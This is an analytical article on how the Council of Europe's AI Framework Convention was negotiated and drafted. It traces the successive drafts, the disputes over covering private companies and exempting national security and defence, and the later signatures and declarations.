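# How the Council of Europe's AI treaty was drafted, from the zero draft to the final text

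## Who wrote the treaty, which drafts exist and how they became public

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires the states that join it to keep activities involving AI systems, from design to decommissioning, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments negotiated it from 2022 to March 2024, ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

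The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, founded in 1949 and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. It has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union, though all 27 EU states belong to both. In 2019 its Committee of Ministers, through which member governments take decisions, set up an expert committee to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. One option in the resulting study was a "framework convention". According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an ordinary convention imposes fairly concrete obligations and gives people rights, while a framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves each state wide discretion over how to carry them out. The experts thought that detailed rules were premature and that rigid rules risked harming innovation, and they expected more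 states to join a looser text.

In April 2023, negotiators had still not formally agreed to call the treaty a "Framework" convention. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) for that month puts the word in square brackets, which marked unsettled wording. By the June meeting, the brackets had gone.

### Members, observers and the late arrival of the EU

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), chaired by the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, began work in 2022. At its first meeting, in April, it gave him the job of preparing a first text, according to the Council of Europe. Only the 46 member states could vote. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico were observers. Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay joined them in October 2023, and Australia in December. International organisations, NGOs and business groups were also observers, but in practice their status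 was quite different from that of the observer states.

States without a vote could still refuse to sign, and that possibility was enough to sway many members. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a Global Public Policy Institute study that draws on interviews with participants, found that the European Commission and several EU governments cared more about a wide membership than about an ambitious text. The EU was about to bind its own members through its AI Act, so the treaty's contribution would be its reach beyond Europe. That reach would shrink without the American, Canadian and Japanese signatures, according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*.

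The law firm Akin Gump reported in *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) that observer states threatened to stay out of the treaty over its treatment of private companies. The note needs some care because it counts the United Kingdom, a full member with a vote, among the observers and is dated almost two weeks before the meeting it describes. Hoxtell's interviews support the broader claim that Washington and the Commission set much of the agenda. Stoyanova, however, considers the influence of any single state difficult to document.

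The Commission joined the negotiations late. Where a treaty touches matters that EU law reserves to the Union, the Commission negotiates for the member states, but it needs their authorisation first. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a report by the news outlet Euractiv that in August 2022 the Commission wrote to EU governments telling them to hold back from the talks. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the September plenary, the EU delegation announced there that neither the Commission nor any EU state could yet take an official position on the draft, though they could ask questions. Well over half of the voting members therefore attended the first reading but could not negotiate.

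The Commission received its negotiating mandate on 21 November 2022. By then CAI had moved its November plenary to January 2023, a delay of seven weeks. The reasons given in the official minutes are scheduling conflicts and delegations' need to coordinate their positions. Hoxtell's interviewees said Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had their mandate, because the AI Act was at a critical stage and the treaty must not conflict with it. Serious negotiation began only in the spring of 2023. Eight civil society groups had already protested, according to CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development*.

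CAI was supposed to finish by September 2023. In April it doubted that it could, and by October it was working towards March 2024. The EU's late negotiating mandate explains part of the delay, but it can hardly explain all of it, since delegations were still far apart in October, almost a year after the EU received that mandate.

### The states-only drafting group

CAI decided to exclude NGOs from the drafting in September 2022, four months before press reports of January 2023 made the exclusion widely known. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) for 21–23 September records that CAI set up a drafting group of "potential Parties" to the convention, meaning states and the EU. This wording gave the United States, Canada and Japan seats in the group, although they had no vote, and kept out NGOs and companies.

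Whether CAI agreed to this in September is disputed. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business association with observer status, reported in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023) that the United States proposed the group and Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in favour. It said the motion was never formally approved by consensus, but the minutes presented it as approved. Euractiv's account, which Statewatch quotes, agrees on these points and adds that the United States had pressured the secretariat and wanted to stop countries' positions becoming public.

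The ICC's account carries weight because it comes from a named organisation that followed the meetings, though the new rule also excluded the ICC. The list of decisions is evidence against that account because it is dated the last day of the September meeting, but the date doesn't establish what delegates thought they were agreeing to. The claim that the secretariat was pressured is weaker because it rests only on Euractiv's anonymous sources.

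In January the excluded groups tried to reverse the decision. AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials, the Centre for AI and Digital Policy and others wrote to the chair asking for seats in the drafting group or, failing that, permission to observe. Four member states favoured letting them observe more closely, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the January session, which does not name the states. The ICC identified Slovenia and Austria as sympathetic. It reported that opinion shifted when the United Kingdom and the EU suggested keeping the decision, which the United States had proposed, and that the other countries then agreed.

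### The argument over secrecy

Schneider defended the arrangement in January and again in February. He argued that delegates in international negotiations must be able to take a position without the newspapers reporting it. He said NGOs would still have a say because a plenary would be held before and after each drafting session. Within days of a session, every observer would also receive the new text with reasons for the changes and could propose amendments. Officials told Hoxtell that a smaller group also worked faster and that leaks had been complicating the talks.

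Stoyanova traces the practice of keeping preparatory papers confidential to the 1960s, when the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly asked for the papers of the organisation's treaties to be public and the Committee of Ministers refused. As a compromise, each convention now comes with an explanatory report that clarifies the text without revealing who wanted what.

Critics thought this tradition was a poor fit for AI. *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*, published on Verfassungsblog on 24 January 2023, called the decision contrary to CAI's own terms of reference and to a 2020 resolution on the democratic governance of AI. NGO representatives also complained to Hoxtell that they had little time to comment and that the classification of documents made it hard for outside groups to consult their own members.

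The official papers support the critics' complaints about timing. In January 2023 the chair apologised for a draft that he had finished only the week before. In December 2023 the plenary received the updated text one day before it met, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on that session. CAI made some concessions. The chair met separately with the excluded delegations in October, and in December the drafting group met before the plenary so that outsiders could respond to the new text. But when CAI approved the treaty in March 2024, the European network of national human rights institutions objected both to its content and to the way CAI had examined it, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) on the final session.

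The case for confidentiality is strongest for what delegates said in meetings and much weaker for the drafts, which name no country. CAI partly conceded this by publishing several drafts.

### The texts in order

| Date | Text | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | Original zero draft | CAI(2022)07 | Chair's text; restricted; public through a leak in January 2023 |
| 6 January 2023 | Revised zero draft | CAI(2023)01 | Chair's text; official release agreed in February 2023 |
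| 7 July 2023 | July 2023 draft | CAI(2023)18 | Public; provisionally agreed articles mixed with chair's proposals |
| 18 December 2023 | December 2023 draft | CAI(2023)28 | Public; outcome of CAI's second reading |
| 19 January 2024 | Drafting group's revision | CAI(2023)28rev1 | Sent to CAI only |
| 26 January 2024 | January 2024 text | – | Unpublished; known from Euractiv's report |
| 15 March 2024 | Text agreed by CAI on 14 March | CM(2024)52-prov1 | Restricted at first; leaked in March |
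| 30 April 2024 | Second provisional version | CM(2024)52-prov2 | Approved by the Ministers' Deputies |
| 17 May 2024 | Final text | CM(2024)52-final | Adopted by the Committee of Ministers |

Writers commonly mistake the date on the cover of the original zero draft (first row), 30 June 2022, for the date it became public. Stoyanova does this, but CAI's September agenda lists the document as restricted, her own footnote gives it the same label, and the copy she links to is the one Statewatch published the following January. The drafts' names are also confused. In *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI*, an academic research group that obtained the text of 6 January 2023 called it the "zero" draft, which is the name of the earlier document.

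The chair and the secretariat wrote both zero drafts. According to its disclaimer, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) does not reflect the outcome of negotiations. CAI accepted the draft as a basis for work in January 2023 and expressly left open each delegation's position on its substance.

The July 2023 draft, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is harder to interpret because it includes proposals by the chair that CAI had not yet discussed. An asterisk marks these proposals. It appears on 21 of the 34 articles, including the first 16, which cover scope, principles, remedies and the rules on risk. Most of the unmarked articles concern procedure, such as amendments and entry into force, because CAI worked on the final clauses first, in January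 and February, and began the core chapters only in April. The asterisks matter because Stoyanova dates the main substantive changes to this draft. If a right was in the January 2023 draft but not in the July one, the chair had left it out of the proposal after a first round of debate, and CAI had not yet agreed to drop it.

By December the committee had replaced the chair as the draft's author. The secretariat told delegations that it wanted a committee draft as the basis for the last round. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) puts disputed wording in square brackets, in places with rival options side by side. The text outside the brackets was not fully settled either, because every provision remained subject to "preliminary scrutiny reservations", which let delegations return to it after checking it at home. The secretariat colour-coded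 the January revision. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) on that month's session, the chair asked delegations to leave the black text alone and look for compromises on the red.

The document still changed after CAI approved it on 14 March. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), issued the next day, keeps the earlier drafts' title, "on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy and the rule of law". On 20 March, the Committee of Ministers sent it to the Parliamentary Assembly for an opinion. On 30 April, the Ministers' Deputies, who act for the ministers between sessions, approved a second provisional version under a new title, "on Artificial Intelligence *and* Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law", as Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* records. The text that the Council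 of Europe (2024) adopted on 17 May kept this title, which sets AI apart from the other three subjects instead of listing it as one of four. Only the title change is visible on the covers, but the new version number means that the secretariat reissued the whole text, so quotations from the March document need checking against the adopted one.

### The leaks and how far to trust them

Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, made the most useful disclosure in January 2023, when it published the original zero draft together with comments that states, companies and NGOs had submitted by early September 2022. The states' comments remain a rare record of governments' views in their own words, although British officials, writing between two administrations, gave only "initial official-level views". Switzerland, the chair's own country, had asked in its comments for the draft to be made public.

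At the next plenary, on 1–3 February, Schneider condemned recent breaches of confidentiality, including references to particular delegations' positions, as unacceptable. The secretariat raised the classification of CAI's papers from "restricted" to "confidential". The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) shows that CAI also ordered the release of the revised zero draft at this meeting. Both steps fit the chair's reasoning that texts could be published as long as delegations' positions stayed confidential.

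The last major leak came in March 2024, when the technology journalist Luca Bertuzzi released an unofficial copy of the text CAI had just agreed. CADE's *Council of Europe* (2024) described the copy as subject to change. The official version was to stay restricted only until the Committee of Ministers had examined it, which was on the agenda for 20 March, so the leak may have preceded the official release by only days.

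Leaked drafts can be compared with published ones, but most reports of who wanted each change can't be checked against public records. When Stoyanova asked the secretariat for the negotiating papers, it replied in April 2025 that the preparatory works, "including the positions of different states, are not publicly accessible". Euractiv's reporting fills some of the gap, but often without names. For example, *EU’s AI ambitions at risk*, published on 6 June 2023, reports that "certain governments" want to turn rights into principles and "some countries" want discretion to restrict remedies.

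Summaries of the drafts can also be misleading. Statewatch described the original zero draft as covering only AI operated by the public sector, but Stoyanova cites Article 4 of both zero drafts as covering activities by "public or private actors". A draft's wording, where available, should take precedence over any description of it.

Hoxtell's interviews, published in November 2025, are the fullest later evidence on who wanted what. The interviewees took part in the negotiation, but the study cites the interviews by number, and the participants were recalling talks that had ended the year before. The study is also not wholly independent of the leaks, because it relies partly or entirely on Bertuzzi's articles for several positions, including the EU's on private companies.

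## Whether the treaty should bind private companies

The treatment of private companies was among the questions that divided the negotiators most sharply. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so no draft could oblige a company directly. Governments disagreed over whether each state would have to make its companies follow the treaty's rules. The rival wordings can be compared using the example of a private firm with no government contract whose software screens job applications and rejects a candidate.

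### The scope clause in the first drafts

Article 4(2) of the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". Article 8 listed employment among essential areas of life, alongside health, housing and finance. Article 25 required states to ensure that AI "providers" and "users" reduced risks and kept records. A provider was anyone who developed a system to put it into service, and a user was anyone who used one in their own name. In the example, the software's developer is the provider and the hiring firm is the user, so the state would have had to make both reduce risks and keep records.

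Even this draft was weaker than its scope clause suggests. Article 8 required states to ensure that AI in essential areas complied with domestic and international law only "insofar as these require" public and private actors to respect human rights. If a country's law allowed private employers to discriminate on some ground, Article 8 offered a job candidate rejected on that ground little more than official guidance to employers.

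In the Council of Europe's July 2023 draft, the chair proposed a scope clause that did not mention public or private actors. The convention would apply to AI systems with "the potential to interfere with" human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and Article 5 covered "all activities" connected with designing, developing, using or retiring such systems. The draft also dropped the provider and user roles. States still had to require documentation and preventive measures, but the text no longer specified who had to carry them out. On the most natural reading, the hiring firm's software would still fall within the treaty because it could discriminate. If it did discriminate, the state would have had to make sure the candidate could get enough information to contest the decision.

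Articles 8 and 25 of the revised zero draft both begin with a duty on "Each Party", so they would have affected companies only through national law. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, places obligations on companies directly, as Stoyanova points out. Stoyanova also argues that the treaty's earlier drafts regulated private actors directly and that the July draft ended this, but the first part of that claim is too strong.

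The July draft's scope clause didn't mention companies, so a government could now argue that it didn't cover them. Hoxtell found that private-sector attendance at plenaries fell considerably after the draft's release, which suggests that businesses may have noticed the change. But the drop doesn't show how they read the clause, because Hoxtell's interviewees also said that companies had realised early on that a treaty of general principles would create no new direct obligations for them.

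### The American opt-in proposal

At CAI's plenary around the start of June 2023, a few weeks before the July draft, the United States proposed a much narrower rule. It would have let a Party "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply within its jurisdiction" beyond AI designed, developed or used "by or on behalf of the Party". Euractiv saw the proposal and published its wording on 6 June. A state that made no declaration would have had duties only for its own AI and that of its contractors, so the treaty would not have required it to do anything for the rejected candidate.

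Euractiv called this arrangement unusual. States normally accept a treaty's full scope and then publicly declare any exceptions. An opt-in leaves companies out by default, which spares a government the embarrassment of exempting them from a human rights treaty. Euractiv also reported that the secretariat had gone along with the idea to encourage wide participation. A single anonymous source suggested that the secretariat may also have hoped for American money to promote the treaty.

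Washington's stated reasons were mostly domestic. Officials told Hoxtell that the United States could accept binding rules on the government's own use of AI but not on the private sector. Congress was still debating whether and how to regulate AI, President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies, and the negotiators did not want a treaty to get ahead of domestic policy. They could accept rules for contractors because existing American law already allowed the government to set conditions for them.

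Accounts vary on which countries supported the United States. Euractiv, in 2023, and Hoxtell both name the United Kingdom, which had a vote, and Canada, which did not. Euractiv also lists Israel, while Hoxtell lists Japan.

### Options A, B and C

The Council of Europe's December 2023 draft reflected the disagreement by setting out three versions of the scope article.

Option A kept the July draft's approach. The convention would apply to all activities in the life cycle of an AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whether the actor was public or private. A private firm using AI in hiring would therefore be in scope, and its state would have to apply the whole treaty to a job candidate's case.

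Under Option B, the convention would apply to public authorities "or entities acting on their behalf". For private entities, each state would take "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention". A job candidate rejected by a ministry, or by an agency recruiting for one, would have the convention's full protection, but protection for a candidate rejected by a private firm would depend on what steps the state considered appropriate.

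Option C started from the same broad scope as Option A but added two unequal duties in a later chapter. States would take "all appropriate measures, including legislation" to make public authorities comply. For private entities, they would only have to "take steps to address progressively" the risks and impacts. This weaker wording resembles the 1966 UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which lets states work towards fully realising those rights as their resources allow. The treaty would cover the private firm, but the candidate would struggle to show that the state had acted too slowly.

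These options help show when the treaty was narrowed. Option A was the broad alternative to a text centred on public authorities, which suggests that negotiators understood a clause that named no actors to cover companies. If so, the July draft made the coverage of companies less explicit, and the decisive change came between December 2023 and March 2024.

None of the three options let a state declare whether the treaty would cover its companies. According to the Council of Europe's *8th Plenary Meeting* (2023), delegations at the December session asked whether to add an "opt-out" option. The minutes don't name the delegations, and the draft published ten days after the session contains no such option.

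### The EU's counterproposal and the January deadlock

The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* reported in January 2024 that the Commission thought an automatic exemption would weaken human rights protection in private industry and run counter to international law. The Commission also wanted the treaty to match the AI Act, which covers both public and private bodies. Commission officials told Hoxtell that the treaty had to make clear that companies have responsibilities too, even if states had flexibility over how to enforce them.

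The Commission's legal argument was strong as applied to European states. Stoyanova compares the treaty's indirect approach to companies with the European Convention on Human Rights, under which states have "positive obligations" to protect people from harm by private actors. All 46 member states already had these duties, so a pure opt-in would have set a lower standard for AI than they had accepted in general. The argument was weaker for the United States, Canada and Japan, which are not parties to that convention.

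To meet American concerns, the Commission offered an opt-out at the January plenary, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a state exempted them. Few details are public, but *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in the National Law Review, describes a time-limited exemption from certain obligations. If that is accurate, a state could have denied some of the treaty's protections to people affected by companies' AI systems, but only temporarily and only after announcing it publicly.

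Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* reports that the plenary of 23–26 January did not settle whether the treaty should bind private companies. The Council of Europe's official minutes, *9th Plenary Meeting* (2024), are much more restrained. They list the "need for a comprehensive scope", covering public and private actors, first among the issues that delegations discussed, and record no agreement on it. Akin Gump reported that it was largely up to the EU and the United States to resolve the dispute before the March session.

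The Commission had a weak negotiating position because many of the governments it represented cared more about wide membership. Hoxtell names Germany, France, Spain, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary and Romania. The law firm's article lists the same eight countries in the same order, so both lists probably come from one press report. Hoxtell also cites an interview, so the general point is better supported than the individual names.

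### The open letters

Campaigners lobbied governments from outside because the drafting group admitted only states. CADE's *Canadian civil society and experts rally against private sector carve-outs* reports that Canadian civil society organisations and experts wrote to their government, urging it to reject any exemption for companies. The Center for AI and Digital Policy made the same demand in its own letter. AlgorithmWatch warned that excluding companies "would send a dangerous signal" by leaving them free to develop and use AI in their own interests.

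The campaigners mainly argued that private companies design and use much of the AI that threatens people's rights. Hiring is an example, since private firms employ most workers in the countries that negotiated the treaty. The EU's data protection supervisor also objected to limiting the treaty to public bodies. It called the weakened text a "missed opportunity to lay down a strong and effective legal framework", according to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty*.

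In response to the letter from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, three American trade groups asked Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, not to support binding requirements for the private sector. The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), the Chamber of Progress and the Developers Alliance were concerned that giving regulatory authority to an unelected European body could undermine American leadership in AI. The headline of SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* gets their position backwards.

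Under every draft, national authorities would have written and enforced the rules for companies, and the United States was free to stay out, so the trade groups' objection misdescribes how the treaty would work. They had a better point if they meant that ratification would commit Congress to a policy it had not yet chosen, which also concerned the American negotiators.

### The compromise of March 2024

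CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe’s AI treaty* reports that the Commission and the American delegation did most of the final bargaining over scope, and that a plenary was convened late in the evening to deal with contentious issues. The official record, the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024), shows only that the drafting group prepared a text and that CAI approved it.

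Under Article 3(1)(a) of the final text, each Party applies the treaty to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". Under Article 3(1)(b), each Party "shall address risks and impacts" from the AI activities of all other private actors, in a manner that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, each Party must declare whether it will do this by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

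The clause combines pieces of the earlier proposals. The first part closely follows Option B. The duty to address "risks and impacts" comes from Option C, but the negotiators made it firmer by removing "progressively" and replacing "undertakes to take steps" with "shall". They also made the standard vaguer by requiring conformity with the Convention's "object and purpose" rather than compliance with "the requirements of this Convention". The declaration resembles the one in the American proposal of June 2023, but it is mandatory ("shall") rather than optional ("may"). Hoxtell credits the Commission with winning this requirement.

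Hoxtell and the National Law Review article both conclude that the opt-in approach prevailed. This is right for Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's main rules, including those on remedies and risk management. Those chapters extend to ordinary companies only if a Party chooses to apply them. The United States also got a text it could sign without openly exempting its companies.

The final clause does not exclude private companies from the treaty by default, so it is not an opt-in by Hoxtell's definition. It is better described as a compulsory minimum with an optional extension. A Party that chooses "other appropriate measures" must still address private-sector risks, and Article 24 requires it to report on what it has done within two years of joining and periodically after that. It cannot avoid these duties by making a reservation, because the treaty allows only one kind, which concerns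 the division of powers in federal states. Under the American proposal of 2023, a government could have ratified the treaty and done nothing about companies.

The minimum is low, however. Under the treaty's official explanatory report, which Stoyanova quotes, the obligation doesn't necessarily require new legislation, and Parties may rely on "administrative and voluntary measures". A government might therefore claim to have met it by promoting a voluntary code for employers. Stoyanova finds the two choices hard to tell apart in practice, since both leave the means to the state. But they still differ for the rejected candidate. If the state applies Chapters II to VI to companies, it has to provide for information about the system, a way to contest the decision and an effective way to complain, subject to the qualifications in those chapters. If it chooses other measures, the treaty doesn't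 specify what the candidate gets.

The boundary between the two subparagraphs may also cause disputes. According to the explanatory report, subparagraph (a) includes private providers of public services and companies under contract with a public authority. A recruitment agency is therefore covered in full when it screens applicants for a ministry, but not when it uses the same software for a bank. Stoyanova expects disagreement over what counts as acting on a public authority's behalf.

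### The Parliamentary Assembly's objection

The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, unanimously approved its opinion on the treaty. Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* dates the vote to 18 April 2024. In its published opinion, the Assembly welcomed the treaty but recalled that it had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors, as it had set out in a 2020 resolution. In its press release, PACE called the separate approach to the private sector "a significant loophole". It urged all member states to choose, when ratifying the treaty, to apply it fully to companies.

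The Assembly could advise on the treaty but not amend it, and ministers adopted it a month later with the two-part clause still in place. Negotiators again answered such criticism by saying that breadth mattered more. Schneider argued that binding rules had to leave governments room to fit them into their own legal systems. Hoxtell found that European negotiators could agree to a more flexible text because it would not weaken the EU's AI Act.

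The argument for a flexible treaty, that more countries will join it, holds only if they do. If the United States signs but never ratifies, the treaty does nothing for a job applicant rejected by an American firm in the United States, just as a strict treaty that the United States refused to join would have done nothing, and it leaves weaker obligations for everyone else.

### Signatures, ratifications and declarations

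By October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Fifteen of the states are Council of Europe members, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. No EU member state had signed separately, because the EU signed for its members.

The treaty was not yet in force. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, and it needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The revised zero draft had required six, including at least four by member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

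Three signatories had made the declaration on private companies, and their choices differ:

| Signatory | Date of declaration | Choice under Article 3(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024, on signing | Applies Chapters II to VI to private actors |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025, on signing | Takes "other appropriate measures", none of them named |
| EU | 15 May 2026, on ratifying | Applies Chapters II to VI through the AI Act |

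In a single sentence, Norway did what the Assembly had asked and accepted specific obligations for companies. Ukraine, also a member state, chose the looser alternative and added only that its measures would be consistent with the treaty's object and purpose. If the treaty were in force for both countries, a job candidate rejected by a Norwegian firm could point to those obligations, while one rejected by a Ukrainian firm would first have to find out what measures Ukraine would take.

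In the EU, the candidate's position depends on the AI Act, which lists software for selecting job applicants among its high-risk uses. Stoyanova notes that a listed system isn't considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. A program that rejects applicants by itself would be unlikely to qualify for that exception.

The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, the countries most closely associated with the opt-in, had all signed without a declaration. The treaty lets a state wait until ratification to make one. At a meeting in April 2026, Canada, along with Moldova and Israel, reported efforts to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). The Trump administration has rescinded the executive order that had shaped the American position.

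## National security, defence, research and the definition of AI

The treaty's detailed rules apply to ordinary companies only where a Party chooses, so they mainly govern how states use AI. Intelligence services and armies are among the state bodies whose use of AI can do most harm to people's rights, so it matters a great deal whether the treaty covers them. The drafts differed on this, and the exemptions did not grow steadily from one to the next. Two examples help to compare the drafts: an intelligence service that uses AI to search phone records for foreign agents, and an army that uses similar software to track enemy soldiers.

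### From an exclusion to a list of exceptions

Article 4(3) of the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) excluded AI systems "used for purposes related to national defense" but had no exclusion for national security. The draft therefore covered software used by intelligence services but not by the army. Under Article 5, any interference with rights by a public authority had to accord with the law and be "necessary in a democratic society", a test also found in the European Convention on Human Rights.

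In the Council of Europe's July 2023 draft, the chair removed the defence exclusion. He proposed instead that states could make exceptions to the principles in Chapter III, such as transparency and privacy, only where their domestic law and international obligations already permitted them. The permitted grounds included security, defence, public safety, morals, the state's economic interests and the fight against crime. These exceptions applied only to Chapter III, so the army and the intelligence service would still have come under the chapters on remedies and risk management.

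The change may have mattered less for defence than it appears, because the Council of Europe's founding Statute already places national defence outside the organisation's scope. But the chair would have had no reason to list defence as a ground for exceptions if the treaty did not apply to it.

A month earlier, *EU's AI ambitions at risk* had reported that the current draft excluded defence and that countries were discussing a broader exemption for national security. The revised zero draft did exclude defence, but the chair's next text reversed this. The article named no country that wanted the broader exemption.

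CINGO, the Council of Europe's conference of international NGOs, opposed a blanket exemption for national security that September. Its position paper, *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), points out that human rights treaties already let states restrict certain rights for national security if the restriction has a clear legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. CINGO wanted the AI treaty either to repeat that test or to leave out national security. It rejected the argument that a blanket exemption would do no harm because the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not bind the observer states, would still apply.

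### The four options of December 2023

The Council of Europe's December 2023 draft contained four rival clauses on national security.

Under Option A, a state would not have to apply the treaty to AI systems that protected "essential national security interests", including through foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence. The exemption applied only if the activities complied with international law, including human rights law, and respected democratic institutions and processes. Option A2 was almost the same, but it did not mention democratic institutions and put the reference to intelligence work in square brackets. Under either option, the search of phone records could be exempt from every rule in the treaty as long as it was lawful.

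Option B would have preserved a state's ability to take the measures that "it determines are necessary" for its national security, consistent with its international obligations. The government would have decided what was necessary, and the interests at stake would not have had to be "essential". This clause would have been the hardest of the four to challenge.

Option C was the most demanding. A state could "restrict the application of provisions" only if the AI activities were necessary to protect essential security interests and complied with international law. The intelligence service could probably have justified not telling people that it had searched their records, but it would have had more trouble explaining why it could not carry out an internal risk assessment.

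The only proposal on defence unconditionally excluded AI "used for purposes pertaining to national defence". The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) still listed the security clause among the unresolved issues on 23 February 2024, three weeks before CAI approved the treaty.

### The exemptions in the final text

Article 3(2) of the adopted text follows Option A but makes the exemption wider. A Party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The interests no longer have to be essential, and an activity qualifies if it merely relates to protecting them. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the type of body doing the work makes no difference, so the exemption could also cover a private contractor building the phone-records software.

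The explanatory report sets some limits. The treaty would apply if the tax office adopted the same software for its own purposes. It also covers regular police work unless national security is at stake. But these limits depend on what a government calls national security, and the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, Babická and Giacomin (2024) note that NGOs and UN experts have already documented the use of national security arguments to avoid human rights obligations over AI.

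Article 3(4) states that "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." A Party may choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence service, but military software is excluded for every Party. The December proposal had referred to systems used for defence purposes. The final wording is broader, because "matters" can also include developing and buying those systems.

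The drafters took the treaty's exclusion of national defence from the Council of Europe's Statute, and the explanatory report says that international law still covers military AI. Babická and Giacomin argue that the Statute also makes the organisation responsible for human rights, which apply to armies too. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets states suspend some obligations in wartime, which would be pointless if the convention did not apply to war. Their argument shows that the drafters could have included some rules for military AI, but not that governments would have accepted them.

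### Whether the international-law condition has any effect

Article 3(2) exempts security activities "with the understanding that" they are consistent with international law and respect the Party's democratic institutions and processes. Hoxtell counts this condition as a victory for civil society. If so, campaigners had won it by December, when all four options already required consistency with international law, and the last round of talks weakened it. Options A, A2 and C had exempted activities "if" they were consistent with international law, so an intelligence service that broke human rights law would have lost the exemption and come under the treaty's rules on remedies. The final wording reads more like a shared assumption than a test each activity has to pass.

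The condition adds little to states' duties, because they must obey their international obligations anyway. It is useful mainly against a government that treats its exemption from this treaty as permission to ignore human rights law in general. The reference to democratic institutions may add slightly more, but according to the explanatory report, its meaning depends on each Party's own legislation.

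No body under the treaty has clear authority to check whether a state meets the condition. Parties must report only on how they carry out Article 3(1), which deals with public authorities and companies. Article 26 requires independent national oversight of the treaty's obligations, but if a state does not apply the treaty to its intelligence service, it has no treaty obligations for that service to oversee. Parties that disagree about the exemption must negotiate or find another peaceful means of settlement, and neither can force the other into court.

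The Conference of the Parties, where members will meet to discuss the treaty, could make recommendations on how to interpret Article 3(2). The July version of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025) instructs the Commission not to discuss AI for national security at the conference or take any position on it.

Complaints can still go to courts and human rights bodies outside the treaty. A person in a Council of Europe member state can eventually take a complaint about surveillance to the European Court of Human Rights, although Babická and Giacomin observe that the court has been inconsistent about how much freedom it allows governments on security. A person complaining about the American or Canadian government cannot go to that court, which is the gap CINGO had warned about.

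### Who wanted the security exemption

The United States did more than any other country to keep the treaty from covering companies, but it argued for covering national security. According to Hoxtell, American officials thought that democracies should not exempt their security services from a treaty meant to set a global standard. Rules on national security would also have made it harder for a government such as China's to join without changing its conduct. The American position fits Washington's general preference for a treaty about how governments use AI.

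EU governments had not authorised the European Commission to include national security in the Council of Europe treaty. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had excluded military uses but did not expressly exempt national security. The governments objected because the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and they secured an exemption in the AI Act. The United States eventually gave way.

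Hoxtell's account of the American position comes from interviews with a government participant and a civil society representative, and the account of the Commission's mandate comes from an interview with a Commission representative. Civil society groups had opposed Washington over private companies, so the civil society representative's support makes the account of the American position more credible. The point about China, however, comes only from the civil society interview. The drafts don't show which delegation proposed which option.

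According to a Digital Watch summary from early 2024, Euractiv said that the Commission's wish to match the AI Act had led to exemptions for security, defence and law enforcement that were "much broader in scope" than the Act's own. The final text's national security exemption is broader, because Article 3(2) does not include the AI Act's condition that systems be used "exclusively" for national security. The Commission may not have wanted this difference, since Babická and Giacomin report that it lobbied to exclude systems developed exclusively for security and defence.

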